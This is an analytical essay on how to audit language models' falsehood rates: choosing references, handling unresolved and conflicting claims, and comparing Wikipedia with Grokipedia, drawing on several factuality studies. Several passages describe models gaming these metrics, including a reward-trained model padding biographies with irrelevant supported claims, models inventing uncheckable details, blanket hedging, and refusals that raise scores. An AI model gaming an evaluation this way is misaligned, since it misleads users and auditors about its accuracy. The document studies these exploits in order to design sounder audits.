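Guidelines can also differ by country. US guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, while European ones have kept the threshold at 140/90. A patient who repeatedly measures 134/82 at a clinic therefore has high blood pressure under the US guidelines but not the European ones. If the question or answer names a country, the evaluator should use that country's guideline. If neither does, the evaluator has to choose one guideline or accept any on a published list. Suppose an audit of 1,000 claims finds 30 that are false under every guideline and another 50 that are true only under the US one. The falsehood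 rate is 8% under the European guideline, and 3% under the US guideline or if either is accepted. A European user would have good reason to object to accepting either, because that counts the 50 claims as true when they are false under the European guideline.

Revisions cause the same problem. The US threshold was also 140/90 until November 2017, when a new guideline made that figure wrong for the United States. Answers should be scored against the edition in force on the reference date, even if it was published too recently for the model to know about it. The publication date may fairly explain the error, but it doesn't make the answer any safer for the patient.

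### When the consensus is wrong

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria were often the cause, but a US consensus panel didn't recommend antibiotics for infected patients until 1994. An evaluator who used the medical consensus of 1985 as the reference would have marked their view as false. A model's correct claim could be marked false today for the same reason, and the failures of expert-written keys suggest that this happens in practice.

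Like errors in Wikipedia, errors in a guideline account for a larger share of the measured error rate as models improve. Suppose a model makes 1,000 medical claims, 40 of them contradict the guideline, and the guideline is wrong about four of those. The measured error rate is 4%, but only 36 of the 40 claims, or 3.6% of the total, are false. A better model contradicts the guideline in eight of 1,000 claims, including the same four, so its measured rate is 0.8% and half of that comes from the guideline's mistakes. If a model repeats the guideline's mistakes, those claims are marked correct.

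One reply is that a certificate can guarantee agreement with the best evidence available on a stated date, rather than truth. "At most 3% of these claims contradicted the guideline in force on 1 October 2026" remains correct even if the committee revises the guideline in November. Patients already rely on doctors in much the same way, and in most disagreements between a chatbot and a careful review of the research, the review is more likely to be right.

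This reply is good enough to justify using guidelines, but anyone who makes it concedes a lot. The auditor no longer vouches that the other 97% of claims are true. A model that contradicts a guideline because the guideline is mistaken gets the same score as a model that is wrong. The score also gives developers a reason to train models to repeat a guideline even when there is good evidence against it.

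A guideline may also differ from the best available evidence. Committees may take years to revise their advice, and a large trial published last month could be better evidence than anything they considered. An auditor who scores against a guideline should name it in the certificate rather than promise agreement with the best evidence in general.

A model can often avoid the conflict by naming the source of each claim. For example, "Guidelines recommend this drug, but a recent trial found no benefit" contains two claims, and the evaluator can check the first against the guidelines and the second against the trial.

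For the remaining cases, the auditor can allow appeals. The developer submits evidence published before the reference date, and specialists who don't know which model made the claim decide whether it should count as contested instead of contradicted. But developers will appeal only the claims that failed, so the same specialists should also review a random sample of the claims that passed, including some that repeat the guideline word for word.

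## Scoring claims on which the reference is silent

A model claims that Maren Holt worked as a nurse. The claim is true, but her three-sentence encyclopedia article doesn't mention nursing, so a verifier that reads only this article will find no support for it. Two-way scoring then labels the claim "unsupported", the same label it would give to a made-up claim that she played professional football.

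### When silence is evidence of an error

A reference's silence counts against a claim only if the reference would probably have included the claim had it been true. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and the reference contradicts 20 of the false claims and is silent on the other 80. The number of true claims it is silent on depends on the subject, since it might support 95% of the true claims about a well-documented subject but only 40% of those about an obscure one.

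| | Well-documented subject | Obscure subject | Well-documented subject, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Unresolved and false | 80 | 80 | 16 |
| Unresolved and true | 45 | 540 | 49 |
| Share of unresolved claims that are false | 64% | 13% | 25% |
| Falsehood rate if unresolved claims count as false | 14.5% | 64% | 6.9% |
| Falsehood rate if they count as not false | 2% | 2% | 0.4% |

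Scoring a claim as false when the reference is silent is right more often than not for the well-documented subject, but for the obscure subject it makes an error rate of 10% look like 64%. Scoring such claims as true is also badly wrong, because it misses every false claim that no one has denied in print.

The last column is a warning for anyone who tests current models. The reference is as good as in the first column, but the model makes only a fifth as many errors, and three out of four unresolved claims are now true.

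### One set of biographies, two references

Amatya and colleagues compared web search with Wikipedia as references for checking a small Llama model's biographies of 489 people. On average, web search supported 35.1% of the claims in a biography and Wikipedia supported 14.0%, although all 489 people have a Wikipedia article.

The two references led to the same verdict on 73% of the claims, but about three quarters of that agreement was on claims for which the verifier found no support in either reference. The average biography had 27.6 claims, of which the web supported 12.0 and Wikipedia 5.5. Combined with the 73%, these averages imply that both references supported about 5 claims, only the web supported 7, only Wikipedia supported half a claim, and neither supported 15. Wikipedia therefore supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

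About a quarter of the claims (7 of 27.6) would therefore count as true with the web as the reference and false with Wikipedia. Some of the seven may be web errors, and some may be in the Wikipedia article, since the verifier saw only 25-word passages that a keyword search picked out. But when two of the researchers later audited the web-based verifier, it was right much more often when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one, so support on the web was usually genuine.

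These figures also depend on how the evaluator averages. Pooling all the claims gives 12.0 / 27.6, or 43%, for the web and 20% for Wikipedia. The published 35.1% and 14.0% are averages over biographies, which weight short and long biographies equally. If a model makes 40 claims about a famous person, 24 of them supported, and 10 about an obscure person, one of them supported, the average of the two shares is 35%, but the pooled share is 50%. The study's average also counts biographies without any claims as zero, which lowers it further. An auditor has to specify whether the certificate uses the average over biographies, which describes the typical answer, or the pooled share, which describes the typical claim.

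Changing the reference also changed the order of the models. Models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO, two of the five training methods in the study, scored slightly below the untrained Llama model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia. FactGRPO's lead with Wikipedia was statistically significant, so a developer who tested it only against Wikipedia could honestly report that the training had made the model more factual.

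When the *FactAlign* team swapped Google for Wikipedia, its counts of supported and unsupported facts still correlated highly with the originals. Long answers tend to contain more of both whatever the reference, so the correlation is little evidence that the rates agree. But the swap did work for the comparison the team cared about. Amatya and colleagues retested the team's published model against the model it started from, using a score that combines precision with the number of facts. The improvement was 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 with Wikipedia. The prompts asked for details on 38 broad topics, which an encyclopedia presumably covers better than it covers obscure people. An evaluator who wants to save money by using Wikipedia can first run both references on a small sample, and should compare the rates rather than rely on the correlation between counts.

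### Obscure subjects

Users often ask about things that Wikipedia doesn't cover. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected almost 8,000 names of things such as people, places and products from real conversations with chatbots. For 52% of them, the web pages gathered as evidence included no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models then wrote a paragraph about each subject, and a verifier checked the facts against an average of six web pages per subject.

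The team broke the results down for eight models, and all eight had fewer fully supported answers on subjects without a Wikipedia page. The models probably knew less about these subjects, and the saved pages probably also contained less of what the models correctly wrote. Two of the eight could search the web while answering and still did worse on these subjects, which suggests that gaps in the models' memory aren't the whole explanation.

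Zhao and colleagues manually reviewed all the facts that the verifier had marked unsupported for 50 subjects from three models, and found that between 19% (GPT-4o) and 27% (Llama-3-70B) of them weren't mistakes. In more than half of these cases the search had missed the evidence, and in the rest the verifier had misjudged it. They conclude that this affects all models about equally. That may be so, but they don't report the rate separately for obscure subjects, where one would expect it to be higher.

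The benchmark also leaves out the hardest cases, because the team removed any subject that had no usable web page. This is understandable, since there was nothing to check claims against, but the remaining subjects have more written about them than the things people ask about.

The problem persists with newer models. GPT-5 scores low on rarely viewed subjects, and many claims in Saeed and Razniewski's model-written encyclopedia are unresolved.

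### Smaller languages

The clearest evidence that silence can distort a rate comes from Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Native speakers checked the facts twice, against the person's Wikipedia page in that language and against anything they could find on the internet. If every unsupported fact counts as false, these are the falsehood rates:

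| Language | Model | Wikipedia page | Whole internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | GPT-4 | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| Spanish | Gemini Pro | 24.7% | 17.1% |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| Arabic | Gemini Pro | 39.1% | 30.8% |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| Bengali | Gemini Pro | 42.2% | 18.0% |

GPT-4 appeared more than three times as unreliable in Bengali as in Spanish when annotators checked its claims against Wikipedia, but equally reliable in both when they could use the whole internet. The gap between the two models in Bengali also grew, from 3 points when annotators used only the Wikipedia page to 15 when they could look elsewhere. A Bengali newspaper choosing between the models on the Wikipedia figures might well have picked the cheaper one.

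The sample was only 32 people per language, and both models are old. Differences of a few points mean little here, but the drop from 39% to 2.5% is too large to dismiss.

Automatic checking had the same problem. When Gemini Pro verified GPT-4's facts against eight passages from the Bengali page, it rejected 47% of them. The annotators who had used the internet judged about 95% of the rejected facts to be true. With Google search, Gemini Pro rejected only 12%, but about 90% of those were also true. When a model makes few real errors, most of a verifier's rejections can be false alarms, even with a broad reference.

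Switching from Wikipedia to Google, a broader reference, led the verifier to accept many more true claims, but also more false ones. Gemini Pro's Bengali biographies contained enough false claims to measure how often the verifier accepted them. It accepted about 3% when it used Wikipedia and 19% when it used Google.

Vu and colleagues tried some cheaper ways to fill gaps in the reference. On a larger set of biographies, searching all of the native-language Wikipedia instead of one page raised the share of supported facts by only about 3 percentage points. English Wikipedia was a better reference than Bengali Wikipedia for Bengali biographies, including those of local figures, though it did worse on local figures than on international ones.

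They also had GPT-4 write background information from memory and gave it to the verifier as extra evidence. This worked slightly better than Google in Spanish but much worse in Bengali, where the gaps were largest. Using GPT-4's own background text is also a bad idea when auditing GPT-4, because a mistake the model makes in both the biography and the background text will count as confirmed.

### Three rates from one set of labels

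Searching more pages doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the Japanese benchmark that Niwa and colleagues built from chatbot answers and vetted websites, annotators found 929 claims supported, 250 contradicted and 559 unresolved. (Another 175 were opinions or similar statements that nobody could call true or false, and the researchers left them out of their tests.)

The annotators nearly always had candidate pages to read, with an average of 9.4 per claim. One annotator who found decisive evidence could override two who hadn't, so a claim generally stayed unresolved only if none of the three found any. The annotators used 667 of about 10,000 different pages as evidence. Most of the others were presumably on the right topic but didn't settle the claim.

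Of the claims that annotators had marked as directly answering the user's question, 30% were unresolved, the same share as among the supplementary claims.

Let S, C and U again stand for the numbers of supported, contradicted and unresolved claims, and let q be the share of the unresolved claims that are actually false. If the other labels are right, then

falsehood rate = (C + q·U) / (S + C + U)

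Every way of treating unresolved claims amounts to a guess about q:

| Treatment of the 559 unresolved claims | Implied value of q | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not false | 0% | 14% |
| Drop | 21% | 21% |
| Count as false | 100% | 47% |

Dropping the unresolved claims, as in the middle row, gives the right rate for the whole answer only if they are false exactly as often as the claims that the reference could settle (250 of 1,179, or 21%). Many evaluators probably choose this option because it looks neutral, but there's no particular reason to expect the two rates to match. q could be higher than 21%, because people rarely publish a page to deny something that a chatbot has just made up, or lower, because true details about minor subjects also go unrecorded. We can't tell from the labels which effect is larger.

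### Keeping the three labels apart

The easiest improvement is to label contradicted and unresolved claims separately, since the verifier has to read the same evidence anyway. Publishing both counts with the number of supported claims lets readers calculate whichever rate they prefer. However, verifiers sometimes give firm verdicts on unresolved claims.

Three labels don't prevent a developer from exploiting the headline rate. Take an answer with 70 supported, 15 contradicted and 15 unresolved claims, and see what happens when the developer changes the kind of claims that the model makes:

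| Change | Unresolved count as not false | Unresolved dropped | Unresolved count as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 18% | 30% |
| Replace 10 contradicted claims with false claims that nobody can check | 5% | 7% | 30% |
| Add 100 claims that nobody can check | 7.5% | 18% | 65% |
| Add 100 obviously true claims | 7.5% | 8% | 15% |

The second row is the worst case. Anyone who reads the minutes can catch a model that invents Holt's vote on the library, but nobody can catch one that invents what she said to a friend on the way home. A model that switches from the first kind of invention to the second scores better on two of the three rates, although the user gets just as many false statements.

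Counting unresolved claims as false prevents that trick but encourages models to pad their answers with supported claims that don't address the question. Amatya and colleagues observed this in a model trained with a reward for supported claims. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model admitted that it knew nothing about him, then explained that garden designers think about climate and soil. The verifier found support for nearly every claim. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple.

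The model padded its answers without being told to, as did the other models in the study that wrote long answers. About two fifths of their long answers contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the average share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general questions. Any evaluator who counts unresolved claims as false should include a relevance check and read some of the claims it removes.

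### Reporting a range

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess q can report both extremes. For the Japanese claims, the falsehood rate is at least 14% and at most 47%. The width of the range is U / (S + C + U), or one minus the coverage, which is 32 points here. A wide range shows that the reference was a poor match for the questions, which a single rate of 21% would not show.

The range is reliable only if the supported and contradicted labels are correct. It also doesn't include sampling error, so an auditor who tested only a few hundred claims has to widen it at both ends.

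A developer will naturally advertise the lower end. If two models have ranges of 5% to 30% and 12% to 20%, the first model's developer can claim "as low as 5%", and nobody can prove from the counts that the second model is better. The first model may have got its low figure by making claims that are hard to check. A certificate should use the upper end, because a model can't lower it by making uncheckable claims.

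Using the upper end, however, gives developers a reason to leave out languages that the reference covers poorly. By that measure, GPT-4's rate in Bengali would have been 38.8% with Wikipedia as the reference, against 2.5% with the internet. A developer could respond by paying for a better reference, but leaving Bengali out of the audit is cheaper. An auditor should therefore choose the languages and subjects based on what users actually ask, rather than accept a list from the developer.

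### Researching a sample of the unresolved claims

Researching every unresolved claim in depth is too expensive, but the auditor can do this for a random sample and use the results to estimate q. The research might involve reading PDFs, paying for archive access, telephoning the council or asking a specialist.

Suppose an auditor draws 100 of the 559 unresolved Japanese claims. Researchers find that 60 are true and 20 are false, and they can't settle the other 20. Then q in the sample is between 20% and 40%, depending on those last 20. The formula then gives a falsehood rate between 21% and 27%. Sampling error adds two or three points at each end, so the final range is roughly 18% to 30%. That's still wide, but much narrower than 14% to 47%, and it took 100 investigations instead of 559.

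The saving depends on how many claims the researchers settle. If they settle only ten, three of them false, q could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, and the range for the falsehood rate barely shrinks, to between 15% and 44% before sampling error. Such a result is plausible, since the VeriScore team's extra searches settled almost none of the claims that its annotators had left open. It makes sense to start with 20 or 30 claims and continue only if the extra research settles enough of them to be useful.

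The sample of claims has to be random. If researchers pick the claims that look easiest to settle, the result applies only to easy claims. If the developer can choose which claims to submit evidence for, it will choose the true ones. It could also read the model's answer and then publish a page that supports a claim in it. The auditor should therefore accept only evidence that existed before the model answered, and should draw the sample after the answers are final.

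Even the deeper research would not catch a model that invents claims nobody can check. Those claims would stay unresolved and keep the upper end of the range high, which is another reason to publish the upper end along with the best estimate.

### Separate rates for well-documented and obscure subjects

A single error rate for all subjects may not match the rate any user encounters. Suppose 900 claims concern well-documented subjects and 27 of them lack support, while another 100 concern obscure subjects and 40 lack support. If unsupported claims count as false, the overall error rate is 6.7%, but the rate is 3% for well-documented subjects and 40% for obscure ones. The 40% mostly reflects how little the evaluator knows about obscure subjects.

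Publishing results for the two groups separately lets an auditor draw strong conclusions about the first while acknowledging how little is known about the second. It also shows where to spend the research budget, since most of the uncertainty about obscure subjects comes from unresolved claims.

The auditor has to decide what counts as well documented. The criterion could be the number of independent web pages about a subject, page views, or the existence of a Wikipedia article in the user's language. Zhao and colleagues also sorted subjects by the probability a small language model assigned to their names. This measure is easy to calculate, but it depends on what the model has learned and how unusual the name is, so a famous person with an odd name could be classed as obscure.

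Developers can exploit separate rates by having the model refuse difficult questions. In the *WildHallucinations* study, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest average share of supported facts, 93.4%, ahead of GPT-4o's 92.3%. But it answered only 73% of the questions, while GPT-4o answered 95%. On the 5,891 subjects that the top five models all answered, GPT-4o led 95.1% to 93.7%.

Refusing to answer can be legitimate, and a user may well prefer "I don't know" to an invented biography. But readers need to see how often a model refuses, so the auditor should publish the share of questions answered next to each group's rate. The auditor should also assign groups based on the question, not the claims in the answer. Otherwise, a model that lacks information about the humorist Shaolin can write about the famous temple instead, and its claims will be counted with those on well-documented subjects.

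## Scoring claims on which sources conflict

The press release from Maren Holt's party supports the claim that she voted against closing the library, but the newspaper's report contradicts it. An evaluator who has both documents still needs a rule for deciding whether the claim counts as false.

Sources often conflict about a claim. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false and retrieved the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 judged that 611 of the claims (19%) had some pages supporting them and others contradicting them. That share may be unusually high, because fact-checkers pick claims that are already in dispute. But *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 25% of questions, even unambiguous ones, turn up contradictory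 evidence.

### Why sources disagree

Sometimes sources conflict because one is unreliable, and the evaluator should then discard the bad report and score the claim against the good one. For example, Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism, while the BBC contradicted the story. Pogba himself denied it, so it is easy to tell which report to discard.

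Sources conflict on the claim "Holt chairs the housing committee" because the encyclopedia article is out of date. Scoring the claim as of a reference date resolves the conflict, provided the verifier can tell how old each page is.

In other cases both sources are right but use different definitions. Some pages in Liu and colleagues' search results rank the University of Phoenix as the biggest university in the United States by total enrolment, including online students. Others rank the University of Central Florida first because they count only students who attend in person. As with the two blood pressure thresholds, the evaluator should apply the definition that the question implies. If the question implies none, a good answer would state which definition it uses.

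Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. *ConflictScore* includes the test claim that cats can truly understand human emotions. Some specialists accept this claim and others reject it, so an evaluator who labels it true or false is guessing.

Finally, governments or communities may dispute a claim. "The Falkland Islands belong to the United Kingdom" is true according to the British government and false according to Argentina's. More research won't settle this, because the two governments agree about who runs the islands but not about who has the right to. Casualty figures are different because a correct number exists, even if nobody can now establish it. The official British count for the Amritsar massacre of 1919 was 379 dead, but the Indian National Congress put the figure at about 1,000. Here too, a model can avoid taking sides by attributing each claim. For example, British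 and Argentine sources would both support "Britain governs the Falklands and Argentina claims them."

### Six ways to count the same claims

Suppose a model makes 100 claims. All the sources support 80 of them, and all the sources contradict 5. The other 15 have sources on both sides, and for 6 of those, most sources contradict the claim. The model presents 9 of the 15 as settled and acknowledges the dispute in the other 6.

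| Rule | Claims counted as false | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| A claim passes if any source supports it | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| A claim fails if any source contradicts it | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| The majority of sources decides | 11 of 100 | 11% |
| More credible sources count for more | 5 to 20 of 100, depending on the weights | 5% to 20% |
| A contested claim fails only if the answer presents the matter as settled | 14 of 100 | 14% |
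| Contested claims drop out | 5 of 85 | 5.9% |

Many evaluators use the first rule without having chosen it. Liu and colleagues point out that FActScore treats its whole corpus as a single source, so one supporting document is enough. In their example, an answer makes six claims. At least one document supports each claim, but other documents contradict four of them. FActScore would still give the answer a perfect score.

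Results under the first two rules also depend on how many pages the evaluator reads. If each page has a 2% chance of wrongly contradicting a true claim, independently of the others, then under the second rule an evaluator who reads one page fails 2% of the true claims, and one who reads ten fails 18%. Similarly, reading more pages lets more false claims pass under the first rule. Two auditors who both say "any contradiction counts" can therefore get very different rates just because one of them read more pages.

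Majority voting is less sensitive to a single bad page, but pages copy each other. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum. When the researchers pointed out that its search results conflicted, the model switched to the wrong answer that chewing gum is illegal, because several authoritative-looking pages supported it.

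The contested label fits real disputes best, but developers can exploit it. A model that adds "though some dispute this" to everything would pass all 15 contested claims without being any more accurate. The evaluator should therefore score the hedge as a claim too. For example, "Scientists are divided over whether smoking causes cancer" is a false claim about scientists. A claim is contested only if acceptable sources disagree about it, so the evaluator has to decide which sources are acceptable before using the label.

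It is also debatable whether presenting a disputed matter as settled makes a claim false. Someone who accepts British sovereignty over the Falklands thinks an unqualified statement that the islands are British is true, even though Argentina objects. The statement misleads the user about how much agreement there is, which is a different fault from inventing a vote. An auditor who combines the two faults in one score should at least publish the separate counts.

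Sorting the 15 claims by cause before applying any rule takes more work but gives a better answer. Suppose eight of the conflicts come from a bad source, an old page or a difference in definition, and research shows that three of those eight claims are false. Experts or governments dispute the other seven, and the model presents four of them as settled. The auditor can then report that 8% of all the claims are false and that another 4% present a disputed matter as settled.

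### Asking a model to settle the conflict

Ge and colleagues built the CONFACT dataset from their 611 claims with pages on both sides to test whether language models could tell which side was right. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. The dataset uses the fact-checkers' original verdicts as the correct answers.

Majority voting did very badly. Three small open models each read the five most relevant paragraphs one at a time, answered yes or no after each, and took the more frequent answer. Their answers were correct for about 80% of the claims, but 486 of the 611 claims are false, so a program that rejected everything would have scored the same. The average of the F1 scores for true and false claims, which gives both groups equal weight, was about 46 out of 100. I infer from the published scores that each model accepted only two of the 125 true claims.

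Ge and colleagues blame misleading pages that outnumber reliable ones. Another possible reason is that the models answered "no" whenever a paragraph merely failed to confirm the claim. Either way, an auditor using this procedure would have counted nearly every true claim as false.

The team then gave the models ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for bias and accuracy. Attaching a description of the outlet to each paragraph raised accuracy on the 611 claims by about one to two points, compared with a model that read the paragraphs together without ratings. Using the ratings to choose which paragraphs the model would read lowered accuracy by two to four points, probably because the most reputable outlet isn't always the one that addresses the claim.

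Outlet ratings can't do much better than this if most of the misleading evidence comes from outlets that aren't flagged. The website flagged only 30% of the sources that gave misleading evidence. People don't seem to be good at spotting such sources either, since the annotators trusted about 70% of the flagged sources. Four language-processing researchers who tried a sample of the claims were right about half the time, with or without the ratings, and often answered "unsure".

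*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets better results with a newer method, reaching 88% to 89% accuracy on CONFACT. A model scores the quality of each piece of evidence, and the total for the claim is compared with the total against it. The method leans towards rejection, because a tie counts as "refuted" and a claim that passes must also pass an extra check that rejected claims don't get. That is sensible for a dataset in which four out of five claims are false. But most claims in a current chatbot's answers are true, so the method could wrongly reject many true claims there.

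### Detecting answers that hide a dispute

CONFACT only includes claims with a known answer. For disputes without one, it is more useful to measure whether the model tells the user that its sources disagree. ConflictScore does this by comparing every claim in an answer with every document separately, and labelling each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. It then gives two numbers:

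- the share of claims that have at least one document on each side
- the average share of contradicting documents among those that take a side, so that a claim with nine documents for it and one against contributes 0.1, and an even split contributes 0.5

Lower scores are better on both measures, because few documents should contradict a claim that describes the dispute, such as "some specialists think cats can read emotions, others doubt it".

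Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting documents on 100 subjects and asked for three-paragraph reports. In the average report, between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Telling the models to be cautious and hedge lowered this share by less than two percentage points. More detailed instructions did no better, and made one model's results slightly worse.

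These numbers may make the models look worse than they are. The sentence "A found this, and B found the opposite" describes a dispute fairly, but if the claim splitter cuts it into two claims, each can count as conflicting. Liu and colleagues suspect that this explains why the detailed instructions failed. An evaluator who uses the method should keep the attribution inside the claim. The score also gives a conspiracy site the same weight as a government archive, so it can't show whether a dispute is worth mentioning.

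Other tests gave similar results. According to Liu and colleagues, leading models tested on *WikiContradict*, a 2024 set of real contradictions from Wikipedia, often ignored the conflict and answered with too much confidence.

Verifiers do badly when asked to recognise a dispute in one step. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested simple word-counting programs, small trained models, Llama models and two specialised fact-checking systems on four datasets, two of which include the label "conflicting evidence". The paper reports F1 scores between 0.00 and 0.20 for this label, where 1 is perfect, although its detailed results include one score of 0.22. Random guessing scored 0.13 to 0.14, and most of the systems did worse. The 0.22 came from a model that had read only the claims, so it can't have detected a conflict in the evidence.

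The poor results may be due as much to the label as to the systems, which were mostly old or small. In AVeriTeC, one of the two datasets, the label covers both conflicting evidence and claims that rely on cherry-picked facts. Usmanova and colleagues argue that combining these cases makes consistent labelling difficult.

ConflictScore's document-by-document approach did far better, correctly identifying whether there was a conflict in 93% of 2,293 cases, but the comparison isn't fair because many of those cases contain planted contradictions that are easy to spot. Still, it makes sense to ask the verifier for one simple judgment per document and use a program to check whether the judgments conflict. Of the 50 errors the team examined, 28 were mistakes in the datasets' labels, some because the accepted answer had gone out of date.

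*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks answers against supplied documents. Its verifier can return "inconclusive" when the documents are ambiguous or conflicting and don't clearly favour either verdict. This avoids forced verdicts, but the label doesn't show whether the documents were vague or contradicted each other.

### How often professional fact-checkers agree

If fact-checkers disagree about political claims, a falsehood rate based on their verdicts depends on which organisation the evaluator picks. Estimates of how often they agree range from about half the time to nearly always.

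*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) summarises three studies that searched fact-checking archives for claims that more than one organisation had checked. Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*. Wikipedia's article *Fact checking* also gives the number of near matches for that comparison. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes. The third study covered Brazil's 2022 election.

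| Fact-checkers | Claims in common | Same rating | More lenient comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* | 77 | 49 (64%) | 71 the same or close (92%) |
| PolitiFact and Snopes | 749 | 521 (70%) | all but one, after adjusting for the rating scales |
| Five Brazilian organisations | 142 | 97 (68%) | not given |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rating scales. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", while the *Post* gives one to four Pinocchios. Two organisations can agree on every fact and still differ over whether a statement is "half true" or "mostly false". Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact's scale, told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that ratings aren't perfect but help readers judge how accurate a statement is. However, if an auditor has to reduce the six ratings to "true" and "false", the share of statements scored true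 depends on whether "half true" counts as true. Splitting statements into single claims avoids some of this problem, because a half-true statement often combines a true claim with a false one.

The lenient figures overstate agreement between fact-checkers because few of the claims they choose to check are rated "true". *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8% of about 116,000 rated claims from 39 organisations had that verdict. If two organisations each rated 8% of claims "true" at random, they would agree 85% of the time on whether a claim was true.

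The same problem affects a comparison of verdicts on Donald Trump's statements as president. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, looked for 513 statements from PolitiFact's archive in the *Post*'s database and found 77.4% of them. PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed almost completely that the shared statements were false or misleading. But they had almost no room to disagree, because the *Post*'s database lists only statements it considers false or misleading, and the main comparison left out the ones that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true.

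Agreement is lower when researchers decide what people check. In a 2021 study, three fact-checkers rated the same 207 articles and were unanimous on only 49.3%, with a kappa of 0.38. These figures come from The Patriot Post (2024), a conservative opinion site arguing that fact-checking is subjective, so it had a reason to pick low ones. But *NewsBench* (2026) found similar agreement among experts who verified claims from AI news answers, with a score of 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

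Some of that disagreement is about how exact a claim has to be. The *NewsBench* team had senior fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that an AI verifier had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the verifier was right or the claim was arguable. One answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Two readers who know which restrictions remain can still score that claim differently, depending on how strictly they read it. The evaluator can reduce this disagreement by writing a rule for words such as "all" and "never".

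Fact-checks are therefore a decent reference for blatant falsehoods and a poor one for everything else. They also rarely confirm anything, so there is usually no fact-check to support a true claim. The share of claims confirmed varies by organisation. In the figures that *Fact-check?* cites, Snopes rated the claim true or mostly true in 29% of its articles, compared with 11% for PolitiFact.

### Replacing Wikipedia with Grokipedia

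An evaluator who uses a single encyclopedia may never notice that a claim is contested, because the encyclopedia's writers have already chosen which sources to follow. Until recently, evaluators chose Wikipedia almost by default. On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-written rival with 885,279 entries.

The case for a rival such as Grokipedia is that Wikipedia's volunteers aren't a cross-section of the public, and critics such as Musk believe this tilts its political articles to the left. Research supports part of this complaint. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares 1,394 pairs of articles, cites studies that found Wikipedia neutral overall but less so on politics, with bias in many articles about US politics. Grokipedia also cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia. If its model draws on a wider range of sources than a small group of editors does, it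 could in principle include views that they leave out.

Wikipedia's defenders reply that its neutrality policy and citation rules are public, as are each article's earlier versions and the editors' arguments about it. By contrast, one company controls the model that writes Grokipedia's articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two encyclopedias in full and found that Grokipedia relied less on reliable sources and more on unreliable ones. Grokipedia cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither.

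The study classified sources partly by the judgments of Wikipedia's own editors. A supporter of Grokipedia could reasonably object to the overall comparison on those grounds, though the study also used separate reliability scores. The objection is a weak defense of Grokipedia's citations to Stormfront, but those are a tiny share of its total citations.

Grokipedia and Wikipedia are also more alike than the argument implies. They share 57 of their 100 most-cited websites. An earlier study described in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* found mostly left-leaning framing in both, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. The differences are largest in political and controversial articles.

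This research compares articles rather than verdicts on a model's claims, so this example of the effect on a falsehood rate is invented. A model makes 1,000 claims, 900 about ordinary subjects and 100 about politics. Wikipedia and Grokipedia contradict the same 20 ordinary claims. Of the political claims, Wikipedia contradicts 10 and Grokipedia 15, with only 3 in common. The falsehood rate is 3% with Wikipedia and 3.5% with Grokipedia. These rates are close, but the verdicts differ on 19 of the 100 political claims, the ones people are most likely to argue about.

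Accepting a claim if either encyclopedia supports it wouldn't solve this. Grokipedia adapted many of its first articles from Wikipedia, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. A language model from Musk's company writes Grokipedia, so Grokipedia is a bad reference for testing that company's models. For most subjects, Wikipedia is the safer choice because it has better sources and a public editing record. Neither is good enough alone for political claims, so an evaluator should check these against primary records where they exist and publish the results for political claims separately.

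### Who sets the credibility weights

One way to try to settle these arguments is to weight sources by credibility, so that a good source can outweigh several bad ones. The result then depends heavily on who sets the weights, as CoVer's formula shows.

CoVer gives each piece of evidence four scores between 0 and 1: how directly it addresses the claim, how well details such as names and dates match, how reliable the source is, and how much information it contains. It averages these into a quality score, then adds up the quality scores on each side.

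We can apply the formula to the claim that Holt voted against closing the library. The council minutes contradict the claim and score 1 on every factor. The party's press release and a blog post that repeats it support the claim. Both score 0.2 on reliability and 1 on every other factor.

| Weights and evidence | Total for the claim | Total against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1.0 | passes |
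| Reliability 70%, the others 10% each | 0.44 + 0.44 = 0.88 | 1.0 | fails |
| The same weights, with a second blog post | 0.44 × 3 = 1.32 | 1.0 | passes |

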